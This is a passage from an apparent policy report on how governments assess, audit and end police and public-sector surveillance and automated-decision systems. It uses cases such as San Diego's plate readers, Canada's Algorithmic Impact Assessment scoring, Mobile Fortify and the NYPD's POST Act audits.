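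The searches took place four months before the council's 2025 vote. The ordinance requires the annual report to disclose violations of the use policy, but police did not consider these searches violations. The department's reading of the policy therefore affected what the council would learn from the annual reports.

On November 16 the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to withdraw its authorization for the plate readers. It voted separately, 5–2, to withdraw authorization for the streetlight cameras, and kept dozens of other police technologies. By noon the next day only two administrators, who were working on the shutdown, still had access to the system. The city arranged for Flock to delete any data that police had not already saved as evidence, and Ubicquia agreed to remove the cameras for free. PANA reports that San Diego appears to be the largest US city to have shut off such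 a network.

### What changed the votes

The majority formed because of national events. Whitburn, who changed his position a month before the internal affairs searches became public, said people feared the cameras were helping the Trump administration's immigration crackdown. Campaigns against Flock in other cities also helped the local coalition, which had been organizing since the first streetlights.

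News of the searches then made that majority large enough to override a veto. An override needed six of the nine council votes, and Whitburn's switch had given opponents only five. Mayor Gloria had said in October that limiting the readers would mean "making life easier for criminals". After the news broke, council members Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert withdrew their support for the program, and Gloria promised the next day not to use his veto.

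Elections explain less of the change. Whitburn, Campillo and von Wilpert had all voted for the readers in 2025, so voters had not replaced supporters with opponents. Whitburn may have been thinking of the coming November election, but the majority formed three weeks before it.

The ordinance's disclosures were not enough by themselves, since the council renewed the readers twice after learning about the outside searches. The most damaging information came from a journalist rather than an annual report. The ordinance contributed more by requiring a yearly vote, which the council president moved from December to November 16, four days after McWhinney's report. The vote allowed members to withdraw permission to use the readers two years before the streetlight agreement was due to end.

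## Impact assessments: scoring, exemptions and compliance

San Diego's police had to write an impact report on each technology and defend it before a council vote. National governments ask for a similar document, usually called an impact assessment, in which an agency sets out a system's likely effects and safeguards before using it. But the agency that wants the system normally completes the assessment itself, and no elected body votes on it. Canada's version is unusually exact, because it turns the agency's answers into a score that determines which safeguards the agency must provide.

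### How Canada scores a system

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, requires federal departments to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before putting a system into use. The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The Secretariat, which sets management rules for the federal government, maintains the questionnaire and oversees compliance.

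The risk answers carry up to 169 points. Almost two-thirds of these come from questions about the data (55 points) and the impact on people (52). The others concern the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). Under the wording in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), departments must say whether the algorithm is a trade secret, whether it keeps learning during use, how hard its effects are to reverse and who will receive personal information. Mitigation answers earn up to 77 points for measures such as consulting the people affected, keeping an audit trail and offering a way to challenge decisions.

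A department adds up its risk points to get a raw score. If it has earned at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, it takes 15 per cent off the raw score. It then calculates the result as a percentage of 169, which determines the impact level. The table combines the current score ranges with the main requirements in the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

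| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expected impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Outside review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
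| Final decision | Machine may make it | Machine may make it | A person | A person |
| Explanation | Published in general terms | Given to anyone refused a benefit or service | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval | None | None | The department's top official | Treasury Board |

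The largest change comes between Levels II and III. At Level II and below, a machine can decide alone, and nobody at the top of the department has to approve it.

### A new feature, worked through

In a hypothetical example, a department plans software that ranks benefit claims by fraud risk so that officers know which to investigate. It later wants to add face matching to catch people who claim under several names.

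| Risk area | Maximum | Original system | With face matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| System | 17 | 8 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Decision | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Impact | 52 | 25 | 27 |
| Data | 55 | 27 | 29 |
| Raw score | 169 | 82 | 88 |
| Percentage | 100% | 48.5% | 52.1% |

The department has 50 of the 77 mitigation points, or 65 per cent, so it gets no deduction. Face matching moves the system from Level II to Level III, where a person must make the final decision.

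Suppose the department also improves its audit trail and appeal process, raising its mitigation score to 62, just over 80 per cent. The deduction reduces 88 points to 74.8, or 44.3 per cent, and the system returns to Level II. A score of 61 would have earned no deduction. The deduction rewards departments for adding safeguards, but it also lets them avoid the requirement for a human decision-maker by improving their record-keeping. With it, a system can have up to 99 risk points, 59 per cent of the maximum, and stay at Level II.

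The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, where an unknown safeguard adds no points, but on risk questions it means that a department that knows little about its software can get a lower risk score than one that has investigated it. Vendors may contribute to these gaps, since Kuehnert and colleagues found that legal risk and competition make them reluctant to disclose details.

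### Which changes reopen the assessment

Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, adding face matching to a system would require a new assessment, as would changing which people it affects or using it for another service. Routine maintenance, security patches and a move to cloud hosting do not require one. Retraining the model does not either, unless it significantly changes what the system can do.

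Each new assessment scores the whole system, so small additions accumulate in the total. This avoids the main flaw in the invented council's doubling rule, which compared each upgrade only with the one before. The directive also covers systems that use simple rules instead of AI, and pilots that affect real people, so a scheme like Robodebt or a free trial would not automatically be exempt. However, it exempts systems that only automate calculations, and officials could have tried to describe Robodebt's averaging that way, even though it replaced an officer's inquiries.

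The assessments are weakest at detecting when human review has lapsed. Departments state on the questionnaire whether a system makes a decision or supports an officer who makes it. If officers start approving every recommendation without reading the file, neither the software nor the department's answer changes. Departments must review their assessments on a schedule as well as after changes, so they could notice the lapse in a scheduled review, but they set the schedule themselves.

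### A police assessment, read closely

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police force, uses software called Griffeye to sort seized images and videos in child abuse investigations. An average case contains more than 3 million files. The software recognizes files that police have already reviewed and can use AI to flag new ones for an investigator, who decides whether they show abuse. This can help police find a child sooner and spares investigators from seeing the same images repeatedly.

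The Royal Canadian Mounted Police's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give Griffeye 39 risk points. The maximum was then 126, according to an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, so Griffeye scored 31 per cent, which is Level II. The RCMP earned 16 of the 46 available mitigation points, far too few to lower the score.

Some of the answers are hard to accept. The RCMP wrote that Griffeye does not use personal information, although the system analyzes seized images of people and can match their faces. The RCMP also answered that Griffeye does not analyze unstructured data, which includes images and videos in the form's 2025 wording. But correcting these two answers would probably not have changed the level, because even every available point for data would have brought the score only to 66, or 52 per cent, barely enough for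 Level III.

More importantly, the RCMP rated the effect on people's rights, dignity, health and finances as "little to no impact", mainly because the AI only assists an investigator. That assumes the human check works, which an assessment ought to test. The form also describes the software as "already in Use". Assessing it at that stage may not have broken the rules, since the directive exempts systems from before April 2020 unless a department significantly modifies them. But an assessment is less likely to stop a tool that staff already rely on. The RCMP also said it kept no up-to-date log of changes to the model, which would make it harder to tell when a new assessment was due.

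### How many systems Canada has assessed

Departments were slow to comply at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early report by the Globe and Mail that departments had submitted only one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted 18 in 2024, and the World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 that August. Nearly half concerned the immigration department.

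In November 2025 the government published its first register of AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyzed all 409 entries, from 42 institutions. About 160 of the systems were in production and another 180 were in development. The ratio of 22 assessments to 160 systems, about one in seven, is not a compliance rate, because the assessment count is 15 months older than the register and many of the systems fall outside the directive because they do tasks such as searching documents or answering general questions.

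Das and colleagues found that 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use. An internal system can still need an assessment. For example, software that summarizes a claimant's file for an officer is within the directive's scope. The register's fields, as Das and colleagues list them, cover each system's purpose, status, vendor and data, but not whether it has an assessment. If each entry linked to the assessment or explained why none was necessary, outsiders could find missing assessments. The Canadian government consulted the public between January and March 2026 on improving the register, according to its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*.

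The directive doesn't require assessments of some important systems. It applies to about 97 federal institutions, so it doesn't cover city police. It also excludes the armed forces, national security systems and the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays family benefits. A scandal like the Dutch childcare one could therefore begin in a Canadian agency the directive doesn't cover.

The government's own reviews found similar problems. The third review identified "blind spots" that limited the directive's effectiveness, according to a Government of Canada consultation document. People consulted for that review asked for a public register, stronger oversight and better assessments, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) set a goal to "increase and verify" compliance. It proposed that,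 before a system launches, a senior official in the department sign a statement that it meets the rules, and that the Secretariat publish an annual summary. It also proposed recording how often staff override a system, which could show whether the human check was weakening. Existing systems had until June 24, 2026, to comply with the directive, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada.

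### The American rules

The United States has required privacy impact assessments since the E-Government Act of 2002. Before a federal agency develops or buys technology that handles identifiable information about the public, it must explain what it will collect, why, and who it will share the data with. It must update the assessment when a change creates new privacy risks. The assessment produces no score, and the agency's own officials review it. Because the assessment concerns personal data, it may include little about how often a system is wrong or whether staff check its results.

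The White House budget office addressed those questions in memorandum M-25-21, issued on April 3, 2025. It applies stricter rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system under realistic conditions, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. The impact assessment must cover the system's purpose, the quality of its data, its costs and its likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not develop the system must review it.

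The words "principal basis" make the memo narrower than Canada's directive, which covers software that contributes to a decision at any stage. A police agency could argue that the memo doesn't apply because a face match was only one of several reasons for an arrest. The memo also exempts pilots of limited size and duration if the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks them, whereas Canada's directive covers any pilot that affects real people.

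Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document that they were following these practices, and were supposed to stop using high-impact systems that did not comply. The memo that M-25-21 replaced had set a deadline of December 1, 2024, for broadly similar requirements, so the change gave agencies another sixteen months.

A chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to the budget office, publish a summary and reconsider the waiver every year. Some flexibility is sensible, since a test might delay an urgently needed tool, but the decision belongs to an official of the agency that wants to use the system.

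### Mobile Fortify

US immigration officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by scanning their faces. The app searches government photographs, many taken at the border, for a match, and can return a name, date of birth and information about immigration status. The news site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025, after officers had started using it.

The magazine WIRED examined the Department of Homeland Security's inventory of AI systems in January 2026. According to the inventory, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began using the app in early May 2025 and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gained access on May 20, a few weeks after the budget office issued its memo. Both agencies classified the app as high-impact. CBP reported that it had sufficient monitoring. ICE was still developing its monitoring and said it would identify the app's potential effects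 during an impact assessment it had not yet finished.

The memo requires agencies to assess a high-impact system before deploying it, but gave them until April 2026 to document compliance. ICE could therefore use the app on the street for at least eight months without a finished assessment and still be ahead of the deadline. A grace period makes sense for old systems, which agencies can't assess all at once, but is harder to justify for one that officers started using after the memo appeared.

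The department did complete a privacy threshold analysis, a short form that its officials use to decide whether a system needs a full privacy assessment. According to 404 Media, which obtained the form, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government can keep their photographs for 15 years, even if they are US citizens. The form had already disclosed these facts to officials when the public learned of them from journalists.

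The department says Mobile Fortify is lawful, uses a deliberately high threshold for matches and searches only limited immigration data. It says privacy rules restrict how officers use and keep the information, and it rejects claims that the app violates the Constitution. A high threshold should reduce false matches, though it can't eliminate them. In January 2026, 404 Media reported that the app had returned two wrong names for a woman officers had detained in Oregon.

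Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that a match in the app was a "definitive" determination of someone's status and that officers could disregard a birth certificate. If officers follow that approach, the app has most of the authority over the decision, even though an officer is using it. An assessment before deployment would have had to specify what evidence could overrule a match and how someone could appeal during a street stop.

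Canada's border agency uses facial recognition in a smartphone app for a remote reporting program. The agency published an assessment in November 2024 and updated the record in February 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*. The app serves a different purpose from Mobile Fortify, but its example shows that a border agency can publish an assessment of facial recognition and still use the technology.

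### Europe's delayed assessment

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, whom it may affect, what harm it could cause and how people will supervise it. They must also plan what to do if the harm occurs, including how to handle complaints. If any of this changes, they must update the assessment.

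High-risk uses include most police facial recognition searches, as well as software that assesses whether someone may commit a crime or whether evidence is reliable. A plate reader that only checks for stolen cars probably isn't high-risk. Agencies must send their assessment results to a national supervisory authority, but they don't need its approval to start using a system. Police register their systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see.

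The Act is stricter about live facial recognition in public places, which police may use only for a few purposes, such as finding kidnapping victims, preventing an imminent terrorist attack or locating suspects in listed serious crimes. They also need a law that permits the use, a completed rights assessment, and authorization from a judge or independent authority. In an emergency they can start without authorization, but must request it within 24 hours and stop if it is refused. Boston's emergency clause, by contrast, let police use monitoring software for months before the council learned of it.

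These limits on live facial recognition have applied since February 2025, but most duties for high-risk systems have not begun. They were due in August 2026, but amendments that year moved the date for law enforcement and other listed uses to December 2, 2027, according to *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* reports the final approval by the Council, which represents the member governments. Morgan Lewis advises businesses to treat the change as extra time rather than a relaxation of the rules. For public agencies, the delay also means that more systems will be in use, with contracts and trained staff, before anyone has to assess them. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into compliance.

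### Britain's transparency records

Britain asks public bodies to describe their algorithmic tools instead of completing a scored assessment. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public body publishes a record of what a tool does, why the body uses it, what data it needs and how staff supervise it. In February 2024, the government made these records mandatory for central departments when a tool either significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with the public directly. Police forces can publish records voluntarily.

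Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025, almost a year after the requirement began. This is more than Canada's 22 assessments, but a British record is easier to write and does not determine whether a person must make the final decision. Departments in both countries were slow to publish even though no outside body could reject what they wrote.

British agencies also have to consider how their policies affect different groups, and these assessments can be updated as a system's use expands. Immigration Enforcement's *Equality Impact Assessment* for live facial recognition originally concerned people who try to enter Britain in breach of a deportation order. A later version adds people wanted for immigration-related crimes. Recording the new use is better than adding it silently, but the agency that wanted the expansion also assessed it, and the process did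 not require an elected body to agree.

### Why Amsterdam dropped Smart Check

Amsterdam's Smart Check is the clearest case of a city assessing a system and then abandoning it. The software was supposed to identify welfare applications that deserved closer investigation. City officials hoped it would find errors and fraud more fairly than caseworkers did and reduce unnecessary investigations. MIT Technology Review, the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described the project in detail in 2025.

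The developers chose a model whose workings people could inspect. It used 15 characteristics of an applicant, such as assets and past benefit claims, and excluded nationality, gender and age. The city consulted outside experts and a council representing welfare recipients, which strongly opposed the project. Early tests found that the model wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens. Excluding nationality had not prevented this, because other characteristics can differ between the two groups. The developers reweighted the training data, and the measured bias largely disappeared.

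The system was then ready on paper, and in 2023 the city tried it on real applications for about three months, alongside its caseworkers. The bias returned in a different form, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at choosing applications to investigate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for welfare, ended the project that November, after the city had spent about €500,000.

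The city stopped Smart Check because of results from real applications, not the paperwork alone. It had gone ahead despite the objections of the welfare recipients' council, and earlier tests had suggested that the developers had fixed the bias. Officials had said in advance what the model was supposed to improve, and they could compare it with caseworkers' choices. Australia's Robodebt pilot, by contrast, was never properly evaluated.

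The official who received Amsterdam's results had the power to stop the project and a political reason to do so, because another biased welfare system would have been hard to defend after the childcare benefits scandal. Stopping was also still easy, because caseworkers were already doing the job and the city had not reorganized their work around the software. The city could go back to the caseworkers' own decisions the next day, though ending the pilot did not make those decisions fair.

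## Audit mandates: what inspectors and logs have caught

Amsterdam tried its welfare software on real applications and learned that it didn't work. An audit mandate is supposed to produce that kind of evidence routinely. It is a legal duty to have a system's use checked after deployment against the system's rules. The evidence depends on what the auditor examines. A paperwork audit compares an agency's policies with what the law requires them to contain. A use audit checks what staff did, usually through access logs, which record who searched a system, when, and for what stated reason. A results audit measures how often the system is right, or whether it achieves what the agency bought it for.

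| Audit | Records it needs | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Published policies and a full list of technologies | Missing or vague policies, undisclosed features | Officers who ignore a well-written policy |
| Use | Complete logs, sharing settings, case files | Unauthorized searches, skipped approvals, outside access | A system that officers use properly but that doesn't work |
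| Results | The system's output and a separate record of what really happened | False alerts, wasted time | Improper use of an accurate system |

A police department could have an exemplary policy and a log showing no violations while its plate reader misreads one plate in ten. Logs also reveal misuse only if someone reviews them. Mountain View's logs recorded outside agencies searching its data for more than a year before anyone at the police department noticed.

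### New York's policies were too vague to audit

New York City has the best-documented audit mandate for police technology. Its Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the New York City Police Department (NYPD) to publish an "impact and use policy" for its surveillance technologies. Police must publish a draft policy at least 90 days before using a new technology and accept public comments for 45 days. City & State's *NYPD may be violating police surveillance transparency law* explains that the police commissioner must consider the comments but makes the decision, and that the act does not regulate how officers use the technology.

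Because the council does not vote, the main outside check is an annual audit by the inspector general for the NYPD, whose office is part of the city's Department of Investigation. The audit must assess whether police follow their policies, describe any known or suspected violations and recommend changes.

According to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Issues Report* (2022), the inspector general's first report found that police had largely met the requirement to publish policies, but most of the policies were too general to check anything against. Many used the same wording for different technologies and didn't clearly state which agencies could get the data or how long police would keep it. An auditor can't find that an officer kept data too long if the policy sets no clear limit.

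Police had also covered several tools with a single policy. They cited a lack of time and argued that tools with the same function did not need separate policies. The inspector general replied that the act required a policy for each technology.

Some of the gaps came from the act itself, which called for police to consider whether the *policy* might affect protected groups unequally but did not mention the technology. Police could do this without discussing whether facial recognition makes more mistakes with some groups than others. Only 5 of the 36 policies also considered the technology.

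The inspector general made 15 recommendations. By March 2023 the NYPD had rejected 14 and was still considering the other, which was to issue a press release whenever it published a new policy.

### Five new tools and the "enhancement" route

The act makes an exception for what it calls enhancements. If police improve a technology they already have, or use it in a new way, they only need to publish an addendum to the existing policy, with no 90-day wait or comment period. In the 2022 report, the inspector general warned that police could use broad policies to bring in new tools this way.

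On April 11, 2023, New York City Mayor Eric Adams presented a robot dog called Digidog, a wheeled security robot called K5, and StarChase, a launcher that fires GPS trackers onto fleeing cars. Police also introduced two phone apps that year. One compares fingerprints, and the other displays police data about a place when an officer points the phone's camera at it.

Police wrote no new policy for any of the five tools. On the day of the announcement, they published addenda covering four of them and said the fifth, Digidog, didn't need one because an existing policy on "situational awareness cameras" included it. A spokesperson told City & State that the tools were enhancements to cameras and GPS devices the department already used.

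The inspector general mostly agreed, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024). K5, StarChase and the two apps counted as enhancements, but their addenda left out required information, such as how long police would keep data from the apps. Digidog did not count, because its capabilities were distinct from a camera's, and it should have had its own policy since police first deployed it in 2021. The Legal Aid Society, which provides public defenders, had asked for a harsher verdict, complaining that the addenda were insufficient and that the public should have had a chance to comment.

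The original wording was broad enough for StarChase to be accepted as an enhancement, even though it let police attach a tracker during a chase, when before they had to get close to the car. For the two robots, at least, a proper notice period would have caused little delay. Police planned to start using them that summer, and a 90-day notice beginning with the mayor's announcement would have ended on July 10.

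The audit came too late to affect K5, one of the robots. The inspector general published the findings on May 30, 2024, more than a year after the announcement and three months after police had retired the robot.

### Drones that the policy did not describe

The next report examined the NYPD's use of drones. By November 2024 the department had about 100 drones and more than 110 qualified operators, and it had reportedly flown over 4,000 missions in a year. Its policy stated that one specialist technical unit operated and supervised every flight, but at least five other units had run their own drone programs without that unit's involvement, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General* (2024).

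The policy also failed to mention that the drones could fly preprogrammed routes or fully autonomously, map an area in three dimensions, relay two-way conversations and break windows. Autonomous flight matters most for delegation because it moves a task from the operator to the machine.

The inspector general still couldn't tell whether officers had followed the drone policy, because the NYPD supplied flight records only for the Transit Bureau. After three reports, the office had found many faults in the department's policies but had not completed the check of officers' conduct that the act requires.

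### The 2025 amendments

The New York City Council wrote many of the inspector general's recommendations into *Local Law No. 56* (2025). Police now need a new policy for any technology with a different function from those they already have. The law's examples include aerial cameras, cameras on autonomous robots and cameras with facial recognition. A product with the same function but a different maker or form needs only an update to an existing policy.

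Policies must now give the manufacturer and product name, unless disclosure would endanger someone or interfere with an investigation. They must also name every outside body with access to the data and consider the unequal effects of the technology itself. Routine software updates need no addendum if they do not materially change what the technology can do, though the department initially decides which changes are material.

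The law also requires police to record each time they give surveillance data to an outside body, but it exempts most sharing with other government agencies. Police must still log data they give to the federal immigration and border agencies, except for some criminal investigations by joint task forces. They must also keep a list of agencies with direct access. If a suburban police department asked for a driver's plate records and passed them to immigration officers, the log would not have to show either step.

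A companion law, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 55* (2025), requires the NYPD to audit its own use of facial recognition every year and publish the results. The department must count the requests, the possible matches, the rejected images and the searches related to each of several types of crime. It does not have to report how many searches a supervisor approved, how many led to an arrest or how many identified the wrong person.

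### Better policies, with less evidence of better conduct

On February 4, 2026, near the end of the 270 days the council had allowed, the NYPD reissued nearly all its policies. It now lists 41, up from 36 in the first audit. StarChase has its own policy, as do three types of robot that used to fall under "situational awareness cameras". For almost all the rewritten policies, the list gives a public comment period that closed in February 2021.

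The rewrite changed the status of nine of the inspector general's recommendations that police had previously rejected. Police fully implemented four, partly implemented three, and accepted the other two but had not yet carried them out. The table counts recommendations from the three POST Act reports, using the statuses in the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General* (2026).

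| Report | Total | Implemented | Partly implemented | Accepted but not done | Under consideration | Rejected | No longer relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 15 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| May 2024 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| December 2024 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 32 | 18 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

All 18 implemented recommendations concern what police write down or send to the inspector general, such as separate policies, fuller descriptions and lists of equipment. These are improvements, since the 2022 audit had failed for lack of them. But police can rewrite a policy without changing what officers do. With drones, for example, they could comply largely by correcting the text to match what the units were already doing.

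Police have done less to carry out the recommendations that would reveal more about conduct. They agreed to audit their main facial recognition unit and to track the data they share, as the new laws require, but had finished neither by early 2026. They still refuse to give the inspector general the data-access and retention terms in their vendors' contracts, and they still reject a 2024 recommendation to track whether officers use each technology as its policy describes.

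The council's law only partly explains the change. The New York City Department of Investigation reported in 2025 that police had accepted 21 of the 24 recommendations it made in 2024, on surveillance and other subjects. In March 2025, a few weeks before the council passed the amendments, police accepted all ten recommendations on drones, but by then they could see that the council might soon compel them to do so.

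The inspector general looked more closely at police conduct in a 2023 investigation of the NYPD's gang database, which found that officers had too little guidance on whom to add and kept too little documentation to justify the entries. Police accepted 11 of the 17 recommendations but had fully implemented only one by 2025. The inspector general returned to the subject in October 2025, and the April 2026 scorecard shows seven fully implemented. Police had assigned more staff to the database, stopped considering sealed arrests and begun reviewing whether children's entries should remain. They had agreed to tell parents when they add a child, but had not yet done so.

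### Four reports in six years

The audits have not been annual. The inspector general published POST Act reports in November 2022, May 2024, December 2024 and November 2026. The two investigative reports from 2025 concerned police social media accounts and the gang database. The gang database report examined one surveillance policy, which did not replace a wider audit.

In February 2025 Jocelyn Strauber, then head of the Department of Investigation, told the city council that auditing every NYPD technology each year was not feasible, according to citymeetings.nyc's *DOI's approach to annual POST Act audits* (2025). Each report would instead cover a few technologies of particular public concern. This is reasonable for a small office, but at three policies a year, covering all 41 would take almost 14 years. The office has also lacked a permanent head. *Mayor Mamdani Is Not Doing Enough on NYPD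 Oversight* (Sussman, 2026) reports that the department said in May 2026 that it was waiting for a new commissioner to appoint the next inspector general.

People with complaints also had to wait. In August 2025 the Legal Aid Society (2025) sent the inspector general a letter describing the wrongful arrest of Trevis Williams. The letter asked the inspector general to investigate the NYPD's use of facial recognition and include the results in the next annual audit. The audit that includes the letter appeared fifteen months later, on November 17, 2026.

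That report came closest to a full use audit. According to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), which relays reporting by the news site Patch, the NYPD's Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 facial recognition searches in 2025, about a third of them without a supervisor's review. Officers also broke department policy by searching with photographs of well-known people as stand-ins for a suspect. CaraComp sells facial recognition software, so it has an interest in the subject, but its article is critical of the police.

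A third of 26,000 is more than 8,000 searches, so officers regularly skipped a required human check. The figure doesn't show how many of these searches produced a wrong match, or whether a supervisor would have caught the errors. Reading the policy alone would not have revealed the skipped checks. The NYPD's own annual audit could also have missed them, because the 2025 law doesn't require police to count supervisors' reviews.

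The inspector general again found that police largely complied with the POST Act, but identified gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. Police can comply with the act despite these gaps because it mostly governs what they publish. The NYPD said it was reviewing the new report's 17 recommendations.

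### Illinois follows the data

Illinois law bars police from sharing license plate data to help enforce immigration law or investigate abortions that are legal in the state. In May 2025, journalists reported that a Texas officer had searched plate readers across the country, including some in Illinois, for a woman who had had an abortion. The Illinois Secretary of State, Alexi Giannoulias, then asked for an investigation and began an audit of how police shared the data.

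The office first reviewed search records from Mount Prospect, a Chicago suburb whose cameras were included in the Texas search, and counted 262 immigration-related searches between mid-January and April 2025. It then examined data sharing at a sample of 12 local police agencies. In August, Giannoulias announced that Flock had let US Customs and Border Protection access Illinois plate data in violation of state law, and told the company to end that access.

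Flock said it had been running limited pilots with federal agencies to combat human trafficking and drug distribution. It paused the pilots and conceded that it had communicated poorly about them. The auditors established that a prohibited agency had access to Illinois data, but twelve agencies are too few to estimate how much of it federal agents saw.

A local police chief reviewing only local officers' searches would probably have found nothing wrong. The Illinois auditors examined searches by outside users, and they could compare several departments that used the same vendor. They also had a clear rule to apply, whereas New York's inspector general started with policies that didn't name the agencies allowed to receive data. Even a complete list of recipients would not have shown which were unauthorized.

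### What ShotSpotter's alerts led to

The New York City comptroller, the city's elected chief financial officer, audited the gunshot-detection system ShotSpotter to find out whether it worked. Auditors compared its alerts with what officers recorded after they arrived, in a sample of months from 2022 and 2023. In June 2024, they reported that officers had confirmed a shooting after only 8 to 20 per cent of the alerts, depending on the month.

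In June 2023, for example, officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 (13 per cent) as shootings, determined that 47 were unfounded, and could not confirm the other 771 either way. The auditors calculated that officers had spent about 427 hours that month on alerts that were not confirmed as shootings.

An unconfirmed alert may still have been real gunfire, since someone could have fired without hitting anyone and taken the shell casings. ShotSpotter's accuracy in June was therefore between 13 per cent, if none of the 771 unconfirmed alerts were gunfire, and 95 per cent, if all of them were. The company generally met the contract's 90 per cent accuracy standard because an alert did not count against it merely for lack of evidence of a shooting.

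The auditors recommended that the NYPD publish more data and evaluate ShotSpotter properly before renewing the contract. Police disputed how the auditors had judged it and argued that it helps officers reach victims and evidence when nobody calls 911. That benefit could justify some wasted trips, but to weigh it, the city would need to know how often ShotSpotter led officers to a victim they would otherwise have found too late. The share of confirmed alerts doesn't measure that. The NYPD renewed the contract for three years that December.

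### Audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 also requires audits from private employers. An employer that uses software to substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring or promotion must have the software independently audited for race and sex bias each year, post a summary of the results, and notify applicants. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

To test compliance, Wright, Muenster and colleagues worked with 155 student investigators to search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to applicants. Fewer than 5 per cent of the employers had posted an audit, but this isn't a compliance rate, because outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. Employers decide for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part in hiring for the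 law to apply.

Enforcement depended largely on complaints, although applicants seldom know what software an employer uses. In December 2025 the New York State comptroller reported that the city's consumer and worker protection department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. Operators at the city's 311 helpline misdirected 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

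Both reviews covered the same companies, so the difference in results came from how closely each set of reviewers looked. The state auditors identified potential violations, and the department might have cleared some after investigating. Still, only the second audit revealed that the first review might have missed most of the problems.

### What gave an audit force

Independence helped the auditors in these cases, but it did not guarantee access to records. New York's inspector general works outside the police department and still received only part of the drone records. When the city comptroller's auditors examined body-worn cameras, the NYPD could not supply 11 of the 55 monthly worksheets they asked for, according to *NYPD Does Not Comply with FOIL Obligations for Body Worn Camera Footage*. In Oakland, police failed to produce audits that a council committee had ordered. By contrast, the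 inspector general reported that police had provided everything requested for the investigations open at the end of 2025.

The comptroller also suggested that supervisors review a sample of body-camera recordings and check that officers had reported any use of force, so that oversight would rely less on their own accounts. Auditors could check facial recognition logs similarly, by starting with arrests and looking for searches that were not recorded.

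Follow-up reviews produced some of the clearest progress, as with the gang database, but they can also reveal a lack of progress. In August 2026 the state comptroller found that New York City had only partly implemented recommendations from 2023 on how its agencies govern AI (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*). Without the follow-up, the 2023 audit would have left the impression that the city was dealing with the problem.

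Auditors usually can't force an agency to change, so their findings also need to reach someone who can. Illinois had a state law and an official prepared to confront the vendor. In New York, the NYPD refused for three years to write separate policies for separate technologies, then wrote them within nine months of the council requiring them. The council did not require the NYPD to track whether officers use each technology as its policy describes, which auditors had also recommended. Apart from the new facial recognition counts, the NYPD can still decline to keep the records an auditor would need to check this.

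## Ending, limiting or banning a system already in use

An auditor can recommend that an agency stop using a system, but someone with power over the budget or the department has to end its use. Local governments seldom stopped using license plate readers before 2025, but hundreds had done so by late 2026.

### How many agencies left, and how many stayed

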